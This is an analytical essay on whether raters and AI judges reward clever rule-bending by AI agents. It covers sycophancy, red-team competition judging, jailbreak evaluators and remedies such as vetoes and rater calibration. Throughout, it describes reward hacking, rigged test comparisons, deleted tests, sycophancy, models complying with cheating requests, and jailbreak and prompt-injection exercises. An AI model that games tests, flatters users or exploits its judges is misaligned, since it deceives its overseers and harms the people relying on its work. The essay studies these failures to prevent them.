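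It isn't clear whether users missed the fault or forgave it. Someone who takes agreement as evidence that they are right has missed it, but other people notice flattery and enjoy it anyway, much as the diners in the sweethearting study accepted favors they knew broke the rules. Either way, the fault pleased the rater and took no ingenuity, so a high rating doesn't show that the rater admired cleverness.

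Current models are still somewhat sycophantic. Phan and colleagues asked nine of them for the probability of uncertain events, with and without a hint of what the user believed or stood to gain. On a scale where 100 means moving as far as possible towards the user's view, the models scored between 9 and 35.

Models' sycophancy scores didn't closely match their rates of other cheating. Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 had almost the same sycophancy scores (11 and 10), but Grok had the highest overall cheating rate of the nine models (78%) and Opus the lowest (11%). If models had learned both behaviors from raters' preferences, we might expect those that showed more of one to show more of the other. This is weak evidence, because there were only nine models and their developers may have worked harder on one problem than on the other.

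### Length, formatting and confidence

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared winning and losing answers in several preference datasets. One contains about 50,000 choices by Chatbot Arena users, and another about 170,000 choices by GPT-4, which many developers used as a judge at the time.

| Feature | People: winners | People: losers | GPT-4: winners | GPT-4: losers |
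|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (words) | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Contains bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Has an affirmative tone | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% |

These figures can't show that people wanted length or bold text for its own sake, because a longer answer may also be more complete. To isolate the effect of each feature, Zhang and colleagues made pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. But they gave those pairs only to AI models, so the human results remain correlations.

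Long answers and lists don't break any rule, so a rater who likes them isn't missing or forgiving a violation. But good presentation may create a halo effect that raises the score of bad content. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wu and Aji in which answers with factual errors sometimes scored higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Raters may have missed the errors or underestimated how serious they were.

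A preference for longer, better-organized reports could easily be mistaken for admiration of clever rule-bending. An agent that rigs a comparison has more to explain than one that deletes three tests, so its report may be longer and better organized. An experiment on whether raters reward cleverness should therefore use reports of similar length and format for both violations.

Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive. In the tax example, a preference for confident answers would count against the honest report of failure, even among raters who don't find the rigged comparison clever.

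### When people profit from an agent's dishonesty

The clearest evidence that people may knowingly prefer a dishonest agent comes from experiments in which they profit from the dishonesty. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten private die rolls and paid them one cent for each dot they reported.

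Some participants reported the numbers themselves, and 95% were honest. The others had to leave the reporting to a machine:

- Participants in one group wrote an exact rule for each number, and about 75% asked for honest reports.
- Another group chose one of three sets of example data to train the machine, and about 50% chose the honest set.
- The remaining participants set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy.

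The results were similar in a second experiment with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit from it without having to spell out what they want.

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest 14% of the time, compared with 33% when choosing among the three sets of data. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, but random settings would have raised those numbers too. Most people presumably didn't choose at random, but some may have picked a middle setting as a compromise without thinking of it as a request to lie.

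When another 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about 25% asked for some cheating, and they didn't clearly ask for more of it from machines than from human agents. In a similar experiment on taxes, people asked machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%. But when told to cheat fully, human agents complied roughly 25 to 40% of the time, while GPT-4 and three other models of that period complied about 60% of the time in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment.

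Köbis and colleagues came closest to testing a choice between honest work and a violation. Participants picked an agent after seeing a series of its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

These participants clearly preferred an agent that broke the rules, and they had evidence of what it did. But reporting a six takes no ingenuity, and the dishonest agent earned them more money, so they resemble raters who get a bonus whenever the tests pass. Their choices suggest that some users would reward an agent for cheating on their behalf, but don't suggest that those users would enjoy how it cheated.

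After trying the task both with and without an agent, 74% of participants in the natural-language experiments said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

People may also want machines to be strict in other roles. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants considered using AI either to make moral decisions or to ensure that moral standards were kept. Average preference for AI was higher in the compliance role (46.9 against 34.5), partly because participants thought AI had no selfish reason to relax the standards. So the same person could prefer a lax agent when they profit from its cheating and a strict one when it polices other people.

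### Do reward models and AI judges have the same biases?

AI judges share people's apparent preferences for length and formatting, often more strongly. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. It chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with an affirmative tone 89% of the time, the one with emojis 87% of the time and the one with a list 76% of the time. GPT-4's earlier choices had also shown a preference for emojis, but people's had not.

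Reward models varied more, but five of the six other models in the test favored bold text. Other researchers had already retrained one of those five to reduce several biases, yet it still chose the version with a list 84% of the time.

Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on about 71,600 comparisons, and it scored the answer with a list higher 51% of the time. Adding roughly 500 pairs in which the answer with a list won raised the figure to 77.5%. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a 77.5% rate corresponds to a score gap of about 1.2 points, twice the cleverness bonus of 0.6 in the tax example.

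A few hundred comparisons in which raters consistently chose the clever trick might therefore be enough to affect a reward model. But the added pairs differed only in the list, which made the pattern unusually easy to learn. Clever tricks vary much more, so a reward model may not learn what they have in common.

*HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, one sound and one "hacked". Each model usually preferred the sound answer, scoring it higher in 67.5 to 84.1% of pairs on average. The main weakness was an attack called hedge stripping, which targets how a model treats cautious wording. On those pairs, one model scored the sound answer higher only 21% of the time, and another 40% of the time. This is consistent with a preference for confidence, like the one researchers have found in people.

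A reward model's preferences don't necessarily match those of its raters. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on human comparisons after swapping the winner and loser in some pairs. The average gap between the scores of winning and losing answers halved when about 16% of the pairs were swapped for one model, and 33% for another. As the labels became less informative, the models relied more on length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the pairs swapped, which left the labels with no information about quality.

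Careless ratings can therefore leave a reward model with a stronger bias than the raters had. If a reward model gave clever rule violations high scores, researchers would have to check the original ratings before concluding that the raters admired those violations.

Automatic checks of the outcome can miss violations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined customer service tasks from τ²-bench, the benchmark in the airline case. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned a perfect score on 58 runs but broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them (83%). For example, it sometimes did arithmetic in its own text when the policy required a calculator. The scoring covered only the final records and what the agent told the customer, so it could not detect these breaches, and the perfect scores do not mean they were judged acceptable.

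AI judges can read the whole record and could replace people in an experiment on admiration, but researchers would need human ratings of clever violations to check them. An AI judge's agreement with people on one set of material may not hold on another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted an AI judge until it matched human labels exactly on 80% of a set of 15 code directories. With the same instructions, it matched them on only 51.9% of the full set of 54 repositories. An AI judge that agreed with people about ordinary code could likewise disagree with them about clever violations.

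## How red-team findings are judged

Red-team judges see a lot of clever rule-breaking, because testers try to provoke it. They may have to judge both the tester's finding and the AI system's output. Suppose a tester finds a new way to get the agent in the tax example to rig the comparison. The tester may deserve credit for ingenuity, because the developer has learned about a weakness it didn't know about. But the verdict on the agent should depend only on what it did and how much harm that caused, since customers pay the wrong tax however ingenious the tester's method was.

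Organizers have good reason to reward the discovery of new attacks. NIST argues that security evaluations must keep adapting because real attackers constantly look for new methods, and it considers red-teaming competitions a key way to do this.

### When exercises give credit for ingenuity

OpenAI scored novelty in a 2025 public challenge to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights anyone can download. According to *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), each team could submit up to five findings, and judges scored each from 0 to 10 on severity of harm, breadth of harm, novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight. A duplicate of a known vulnerability earned 0 for novelty, and a breakthrough that opened up a new class of vulnerability earned 10. Infosecurity Magazine also lists novelty among the criteria.

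The rules don't specify how to weight the scores. If the judges added them up, novelty made up a fifth of the maximum, harm only two-fifths, and the quality of the tester's work the rest. A trivial flaw that was completely new could then have tied with a catastrophic one that everybody knew about.

The severity scale runs from trivial effects at 0, through serious harm such as exposing sensitive personal data at 5, to catastrophe at 10. Ingenuity isn't part of the scale, so OpenAI's written rules separate it from severity, but the company named a single panel to judge both. Three of the seven judges came from OpenAI, and others came from Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. The rules don't include a procedure for settling disagreements among the judges.

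A student hacking competition published its scoring weights. According to *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), creativity was worth 30 of the 100 points in 2023. But the teams were using AI to solve security puzzles, so the judges weren't deciding whether a model had misbehaved.

Other exercises reward only results. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* ranks participants by how many challenges they complete. Each success needs approval from two out of three judges, whose decisions are final. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets past a model's safeguards on every question in a test. Such rules leave judges less room to reward a method they admire, though judges still have to decide what counts as a success.

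### Human judges at DEF CON

In a public exercise at the 2023 hacker convention DEF CON, 2,244 people tested eight language models on 21 challenges. According to the organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%. One challenge was to elicit a harmful response with a known technique, and another was to elicit one with a technique that wasn't on the organizers' handout. Novelty therefore determined which challenge a submission could complete, but both required a harmful response.

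Success didn't seem to require much ingenuity. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints a summary of the final report, which found that the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting.

Seven judges scored the submissions, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* (2023). In a trial run at Howard University, the organizers had found that one person could do the initial sorting but final grading needed more than one person. An organizer recalls in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* that he couldn't grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background.

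In the same account, accepted conversations were shorter than rejected ones in 15 of 20 challenges, and the five exceptions were more subjective. Judges may have been more generous to elaborate attempts when the criteria were loose. But subjective challenges may also take longer to complete, and long conversations aren't necessarily ingenious.

The 2024 exercise at DEF CON shows how criteria can change once judges see the submissions. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. A panel representing the developer judged whether each flaw was important, well supported by evidence and inconsistent with the model's documentation.

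Many participants submitted a single prompt that had produced a harmful response. The panel wanted evidence of a systematic failure, so it initially rejected these reports. During the first day, it began paying $50 for "interesting" single prompts and kept paying $500 for systematic flaws. So many people then submitted jailbreaks that the panel stopped the $50 payments at the end of the day.

"Interesting" is a vague criterion, but the payment was for the tester's report and didn't measure how harmful the response was. Reports were most often rejected for merely demonstrating a known type of failure, so a rejection didn't mean the response was acceptable. Using "rejected" as a label for safe behavior would teach a model that some harmful responses are fine.

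Participants who disagreed with the panel could discuss their reports with it, and volunteers helped them argue their side. The exercise also tried out a process that Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, which lets people appeal to a separate panel if the developer rejects their report. Neither the 2023 organizers' slides and recap nor McGregor and colleagues report how often judges agreed with each other.

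### AI judges and appeals

Larger competitions rely on automated judges. In spring 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran one in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their policies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that each submission was judged by a computer program, a majority vote of three AI models, or both. A participant whose submission failed could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at the institute. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first to break a model.

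This appeals process could correct wrongful rejections but not wrongful acceptances, because testers had no reason to appeal when their submissions were accepted. When the organizers checked some submissions by hand, they found several from human testers that had passed the automated judges without meeting the criteria. They compared these to specification gaming and noted that some "technically" passed while violating the spirit of the criteria.

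The judges may have accepted these submissions without admiring the tricks. The organizers thought stronger models would have understood some of the submissions better, which suggests that the judges missed the problem in those cases. In other cases, the organizers hadn't anticipated what people would try, so a judge could accept a submission that met the written criteria but defeated their purpose.

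The organizers used a stricter AI judge when they turned the results into a benchmark. The judge was instructed to give a lower score when in doubt, and to find no violation if the tester had supplied the forbidden content. In tests where the agent had to misbehave knowingly, the judge had to reject cases in which the tester had tricked the agent into a false belief, so a clever deception could count against the finding.

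A later Gray Swan competition tested whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) reports 8,648 successes among 67,634 submissions, or 13%. The rate is 3% across all 271,588 attempts, because participants did not submit most of them. Gray Swan was still holding rounds of such competitions in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

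### How accurate are the verdicts?

Early automated scoring methods often rated attacks as successful when people didn't. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) paid five people to rate 1,361 responses to harmful requests, most of which used one of 17 jailbreak methods. They converted the median rating of each response to a scale from 0 (no success) to 1 (complete success) and compared it with the scores from automated methods.

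| Scoring method | Average score minus people's score | Agreement on which jailbreaks work best |
|---|---|---|
| Search for phrases of refusal | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| AI judge that checks for refusal | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 rating of harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The last column is a rank correlation, where 1 means the method and the human raters put the jailbreaks in the same order. The two simplest methods had negative correlations, so the jailbreaks they ranked highest tended to be ones people ranked low.

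Those scoring methods counted almost any response as a success if the model hadn't refused, even if the response was useless. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training tended to make the model less capable. An ingenious jailbreak could therefore score as a success while producing nothing an attacker could use. Admiration for the jailbreak can't explain this error, because a search for refusal phrases checks only the wording of the response.

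The StrongREJECT rubric scores a refusal as 0. It scores any other response by averaging how specific and how convincing it is. It does not score how clever the prompt was.

Newer automated judges do better, but their accuracy still varies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on two datasets. In one dataset, three people had labeled each of 400 responses as a failure, a partial success or a success. Their agreement was 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The best automated judge, JADES, matched the human verdict on 92.3% of these responses when partial successes counted as successes.

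The other dataset left out refusals, so its 330 responses were harder to judge. People had labeled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. The published accuracy figures imply that JADES accepted about 77, including 10 false alarms, and that a judge called JailbreakBench accepted about 85, including 30 false alarms. JailbreakBench was still 85.5% accurate because most of the responses were failed jailbreaks and it recognized most of those.

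Mu suggests that judges that follow a structured procedure agree better with people. JADES, for example, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. But JailbreakRadar also uses several explicit criteria and did noticeably worse, so structure is probably not the whole explanation. The same researchers created JADES and the first dataset, but JADES also did best on the second.

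High agreement with human labelers also doesn't show that an automated judge is unbiased, because the labelers themselves may be biased. If they judged a response more harshly because the attack impressed them, an automated judge that copied them perfectly would do the same.

### Could a clever attack score higher for the same harm?

A judge's errors can favor one attack method over another even if the judge doesn't care about ingenuity. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives a formula for this. Let a be the true success rate, t the chance that the judge accepts a real success, and f the chance that it accepts a failure:

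measured success rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose two methods each succeed half the time. Let t be the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and f the share of failures that it marks as successes. If t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 for one method, its measured success rate is 60%. If t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the other, its measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal this bias. An unusual method could score higher if it produced strange responses that the judge mistook for successes. The paper cites research in which made-up content in responses caused this mistake, and suggests that some kinds of attack may produce such content more often.

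Scoring rules can also make a method seem more ingenious than it is. The same paper describes a published comparison in which one method was counted as successful if any of its 392 responses succeeded, while the other was judged on a single response. A method that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. When the researchers allowed 50 tries per request, requests with no jailbreak scored 83% on an older model. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model, using a slightly different judge.

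None of these exercises or studies tested whether people rate a novel finding as more severe than a familiar one that does the same harm. The halo effect is a reason to suspect they might, especially when the same judge scores both novelty and severity. OpenAI's scores could show whether novelty and severity were correlated, but not why. New flaws may really be more serious on average, because developers have already fixed many of the serious flaws they knew about.

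An experiment could separate these explanations by showing all judges the same outputs, but telling some that the tester's method was new and others that it was well known. If the first group gave higher severity scores, novelty must have influenced them, because the harm was the same.

### When credit for ingenuity could reach a model

A prize for a human tester doesn't train any AI system, but developers also use AI models as testers. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes Amazon's 2025 university competition, in which five of the ten teams built automated red-teaming bots. If a developer trained such a bot to maximize judges' scores, and the judges gave credit for ingenuity, the bot would learn to pursue ingenuity too.

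Some credit for novelty would be useful, since a bot that only repeated known attacks would find little. But too much would lead it to look for harmless oddities. If the developer added up severity and novelty, a new quirk that scored 1 for severity and 9 for novelty would beat a known flaw that scored 7 for severity and 1 for novelty. The bot might also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as some of the human participants did in 2025, and could do so far more often.

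Developers can use red-team verdicts to train a model away from bad behavior, with larger penalties for more severe violations. If judges exaggerated a violation's severity because they admired the tester, the model under test would learn to avoid that behavior more strongly. That might make the model too cautious, but it wouldn't teach it to bend rules.

Admiring the model's own ingenuity would be more dangerous. A judge who found the rigged comparison clever might call it a minor violation or accept it as creative problem-solving. The model would then receive a smaller penalty for rigging the comparison than for deleting the tests, or no penalty.

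## Ways to correct for admiration and leniency in ratings

The most direct way to stop admiration from reducing the penalty for a breach is to score rule-keeping separately and fix the penalty in advance. Developers can also train raters, change what they see, or adjust their scores afterwards. No published experiment appears to have tested any of these remedies on clever rule-bending, so the evidence comes from safety training, AI judges and staff appraisals.

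### Score rule-keeping separately and cap the total

A rater who gives one overall score can let ingenuity or good presentation make up for a broken rule. If raters instead say whether the output followed the rules and rate its quality separately, the developer decides how to combine the answers. For example, the developer could limit the total to 1 out of 5 when an output breaks a rule, however good the rest of the work is.

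In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge harm and helpfulness separately. The crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgments and 67% of safety judgments, compared with 62% for a single overall preference. Researchers who checked a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall ones.

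The team then trained one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm. They trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. The penalty for harm rose automatically when the model exceeded the limit and fell when it didn't.

After three rounds of training, crowdworkers considered 2.45% of the model's answers harmful, down from 53.08%. Rating helpfulness and harm separately explains only part of this drop, because the later rounds also added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In a fairer comparison that used only first-round answers, training on single overall preferences made the model more helpful but reduced harm much less than training on separate ones.

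A limit on average harm is weaker than a cap on each answer, because many harmless answers can offset a few seriously harmful ones. Some later methods are stricter, such as the one in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) reduced OpenAI's reliance on human raters by breaking the company's safety policy into true-or-false statements, such as that a refusal contains judgmental language. An AI grader estimated the probability that each statement was true, and a formula turned the estimates into a score that the researchers added to the usual reward. They needed only 518 hand-labeled answers to tune the grader's instructions. The resulting model scored 97.1 out of 100 on a combined measure of safety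 and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety ratings. The method needs a capable grader, since the largest one they tried judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest only 44%.

Mu and colleagues also explain why vague instructions are risky. In one of their experiments, some raters favored answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people in other countries. Where instructions are vague, raters could similarly rely on their own taste for ingenuity.

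Developers now use similar checklists, called rubrics, for many other tasks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) scores each answer on weighted criteria written for that request. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when the weights are fixed, a model can collect points for easy criteria instead of meeting the one that matters.

Suppose the rubric in the tax example has five equal criteria: the tests pass, the tests are unmodified, the code is readable, the report is clear and customers pay the right tax. The rigged comparison could meet the first four and score 80%. An honest report that three tests still fail could score at most 60%. A veto solves this by setting the total to zero if the agent faked a test result. It also gives the deleted tests and the rigged comparison the same score, so the scores don't favor the cleverer cheat in training.

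In *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge looked for criteria that the model was exploiting during training, then rewrote them or added a ban on the exploit. A small model scored 82.9 on InfoBench, a test of instruction-following, when banned behavior triggered a veto, compared with 80.8 when the bans were just extra criteria in a weighted average. The veto also led to better scores on two other benchmarks. These benchmarks measure answer quality, so they are only indirect evidence that the veto reduced cheating. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also gives no reward to an answer that fails an essential criterion.

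A veto only works on breaches that raters notice. In the tax example, 30% of raters notice the rigged comparison. If they all reject it, the report containing it beats the honest one 44% of the time, and training at b = 0.1 lowers rule-bending from 2% to about 0.15%. But if the visible advantage of passing tests, q, is 1 instead of 0.5, the rigged report wins 51% of the time despite the same rejections, and training raises rule-bending to about 3.2%.

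A rubric also gives a model new rules to bend. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training on medical questions. AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the earlier version on 78.4%. The researchers had used a strong AI judge during training, so they attribute this to gaps in the rubric rather than mistakes in applying it.

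Developers should therefore keep collecting some overall judgments as a check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites another reason. On tasks where completeness matters, judges who gave one verdict using a detailed rubric did better than judges who checked each item separately, because splitting up the task made omissions harder to spot.

### Judge the method and the result in separate passes

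Separate scores don't prevent the halo effect if the same person gives both, as Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers did. A rater who has just admired the rigged comparison may be more forgiving when they reach the question about rules. It would be safer for one rater to judge how the agent worked and another to judge what it produced. The first would read the rules and the record of the agent's actions but not learn whether the tests passed. This would also reduce outcome bias, since the rater couldn't excuse a trick for having worked.

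The closest evidence comes from AI judges. Yu and colleagues tested a judge on 1,000 ordinary answers to questions about images and 1,000 bad answers they had constructed. Some of the bad answers never stated a final choice, and others were designed to fool the judge. By default, the judge didn't see the image, and it didn't see the correct answer for criteria that a program could check.

| What the judge saw | Correct scores on ordinary answers | Wrongly credited when there was no final answer | Wrongly credited when the answer was an attack |
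|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| The image as well | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Unrestricted, including the correct answer | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |

The researchers suspect that a judge with access to the correct answer sometimes copied it instead of checking what the response said. A person who knows the tests passed might make a similar mistake by assuming the agent fixed the program. But this experiment didn't involve human raters, and it hid information from the judge rather than splitting the work between two judges.

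Two passes cost more than one, and the developer has to decide what the first rater needs to know. A rater judging the rigged comparison must know that the tests are meant to ensure customers pay the right tax, or they can't tell that the trick defeats the rule's purpose. They should also answer separate questions about the rule's wording and its purpose, because people's answers to the two can differ.

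### Show raters how the system got the result

Raters will catch more violations if a second AI model points them out in a written critique, or if the agent reports its own shortcuts. OpenAI tried self-reports in its 2025 work on "confessions", in which a model answered and then wrote a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for this account depended only on its honesty, so admitting a shortcut did not reduce the reward for the original answer.

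That design limits how developers can use confessions. If raters saw a model's confession when scoring its answer, they would mark the answer down, and the model would have a reason to hide its shortcuts next time. Confessions are therefore better suited to measuring how often raters miss violations. An independent critique is safer for helping raters score answers, though false alarms could make them reject honest work.

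An example of good work can also help. When Li and colleagues' judge looked for exploited criteria, it compared the model's best answer with a reference answer that met the criteria honestly. People agreed with 99% of its decisions with the reference and 67% without it. Yu and colleagues found that seeing the correct answer misled their judge, but that judge had to identify what answer the model had given, while Li and colleagues' judge checked whether the model had met a criterion in the same way as the reference.

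Disclosure also shows raters the trick, which they may admire. It reduces rule-bending only if they penalize the breach more than they reward the cleverness, so it works best with a fixed cap. A disclosure can present a shortcut as a success, as many did in BAITBENCH. A critique of the rigged comparison should instead describe the breach and its effect without inviting admiration, as in "The tests pass whatever the program calculates, and customers still pay the wrong tax."

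### Train raters on shared examples

Frame-of-reference training teaches raters a common standard. They learn what good and bad performance looks like on each quality they will score, practice on examples, and compare their scores with agreed ones. *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024) explains that Bernardin and Buckley proposed the method in 1981 as an alternative to warning raters about errors such as leniency, because such warnings had produced inconsistent results.

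Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated a 1994 meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies and found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy. It may not work everywhere. In Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, 47 surgeons assessed trainees stitching and tying knots. About half of the surgeons, chosen at random, had received the training, but it had no significant effect. With so few surgeons, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

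For AI outputs, the examples could include an honest fix, an honest report of failure, the deleted tests and the rigged comparison, each with an agreed score and a short explanation. Raters would learn that the rigged comparison scores no higher than the deleted tests, and that an honest report of failure scores higher than either, which may be less obvious.

The main risk of training raters on scored examples is that the people who set the scores admire clever tricks themselves. Training would then spread their bias and make it harder to spot, because raters would agree more. The examples also need regular updates, since a rater who has learned to recognize a rigged comparison may still be impressed by a trick they haven't seen before.

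### Adjust for how severe each rater is

Exam boards have long adjusted scores for strict and generous markers. A common method is the many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Michael Linacre published in 1989. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − λ − τ(k)

P(k) is the probability that a rater gives the score k, and P(k − 1) is the probability that they give the next score down. The other terms are:

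- θ is the quality of the output.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion.
- λ is the rater's severity.
- τ(k) is the difficulty of getting from score k − 1 to score k.

If one rater's severity, λ, is a point higher than another's, the stricter rater's odds of giving the same work a 4 instead of a 3 are about 2.7 times lower. When several raters score some of the same outputs, developers can estimate all the terms together and remove the effect of severity. Raters may become stricter or more generous over time, so developers need to keep checking their severity.

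Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied a version of the statistical model to an OpenAI dataset in which 15 raters scored news summaries from 19 sources, including several AI models and human writers. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI models. After the adjustment for rater effects, two models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the human writers. The raters who scored one of those two models had been unusually severe. They call the analysis a proof of concept, and the new ranking is less certain because they fitted the statistical model separately for each source.

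This adjustment can't remove a bonus for cleverness, because λ is the same for everything a rater scores. Suppose the deleted tests and the rigged comparison both have a true θ of −1, but every rater adds 0.6 to the rigged comparison for its ingenuity. The model would estimate the quality of that comparison as −0.4, and no rater would look unusually lenient.

The adjustment doesn't solve the problem when raters differ, either. Suppose Ann adds 1.2 points to clever violations and Ben adds nothing, and both score the same outputs, half of them clever violations and half honest work. The model would estimate that Ann is 0.6 points more lenient than Ben overall. Subtracting 0.6 from all her scores would leave them 0.6 too high for clever violations and 0.6 too low for honest work.

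*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) acknowledges that constant severity can be unrealistic when raters treat some subjects differently from others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found signs of this when they compared summaries from different sources. The same rater's severity varied with the source, although some of the estimates came from few ratings. They tried to add a term for the summary's source, but could not estimate the model from their data. A term for how each rater treats each kind of output would be even harder to estimate.

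*Rating the Raters* (2026) argues that when scores fit the formula badly, researchers should treat the poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the quality they are trying to measure. Ann's scores would fit badly because she is strict with some outputs and generous with others. But if all raters shared her bias, the scores would fit well and would not reveal it.

### Plant violations that developers already know about

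To detect a bias that all raters share, developers need outputs whose quality they have established independently. They can mix known violations into the ordinary work and compare raters' scores with the agreed ones. For example, if the deleted tests and the rigged comparison both deserve 1 out of 5, but raters who noticed the breach give them average scores of 1.4 and 2.1, the raters are 0.4 points too lenient on violations in general and add another 0.7 for the clever one. Developers should wait until raters have given their scores before asking whether they noticed a breach, so that the question doesn't prompt them to look for one.

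Yu and colleagues' audit shows why planted items are useful. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers hardly changed with the information it was given, so testing it only on ordinary answers would not have revealed that it had become easier to fool.

Researchers can also plant a bias in the judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge known biases and then trained models on its scores to see when the models began to exploit those biases. Researchers could similarly give a judge a known bonus for cleverness and measure how much training magnifies it. This would test the arithmetic of the tax example without first measuring human taste.

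Planting enough violations to measure how often raters notice them takes a lot of work. If about 30% of raters notice a violation, measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 320 judgments of planted violations, or about 6,500 ratings in total if one item in 20 is planted. Twenty judgments of planted violations from a single rater would measure that person's rate only to within about 20 points, so the method is better for checking a whole group than for ranking individuals.

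Raters may also learn to recognize the planted items and judge them more strictly than other work. Developers can only plant tricks they already know about, which are probably not the ones that would surprise raters most.

### When the rule is at fault

Strict scoring could punish legitimate creativity. Rewriting the tax program to work in whole pennies breaks no sensible rule, but it would fail a rubric with the rule "change only the rounding function". A careless judge might also mistake an unusual solution for a trick. Suppose a judge wrongly vetoes 5% of ordinary honest solutions and 20% of unusual ones. For unusual solutions to earn the same average reward, those that aren't vetoed would have to score about 19% higher than ordinary ones.

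Some safety training has been too strict. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on human safety ratings had a lower combined score for safety and usefulness than one trained only to be helpful (91.7 against 95.8), because it refused too many harmless requests. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes the way Dai and colleagues' harm model learned from comparisons, which mark one answer as worse even when both are harmless. The paper gives examples of safe answers that the model scored as unsafe. For rule-keeping, it is therefore better to ask whether each output broke a rule than which of two outputs broke it more.

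Sometimes the rule is badly written. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric asked only whether the output was "a script". The model wrote Python code. A veto on anything that wasn't a script would have allowed the code, and the judge fixed the problem only by adding that the script had to be for a broadcast. *RubricArmor* (2026) recommends repairing such defects before training begins, so that the model never gets a reward for exploiting them.

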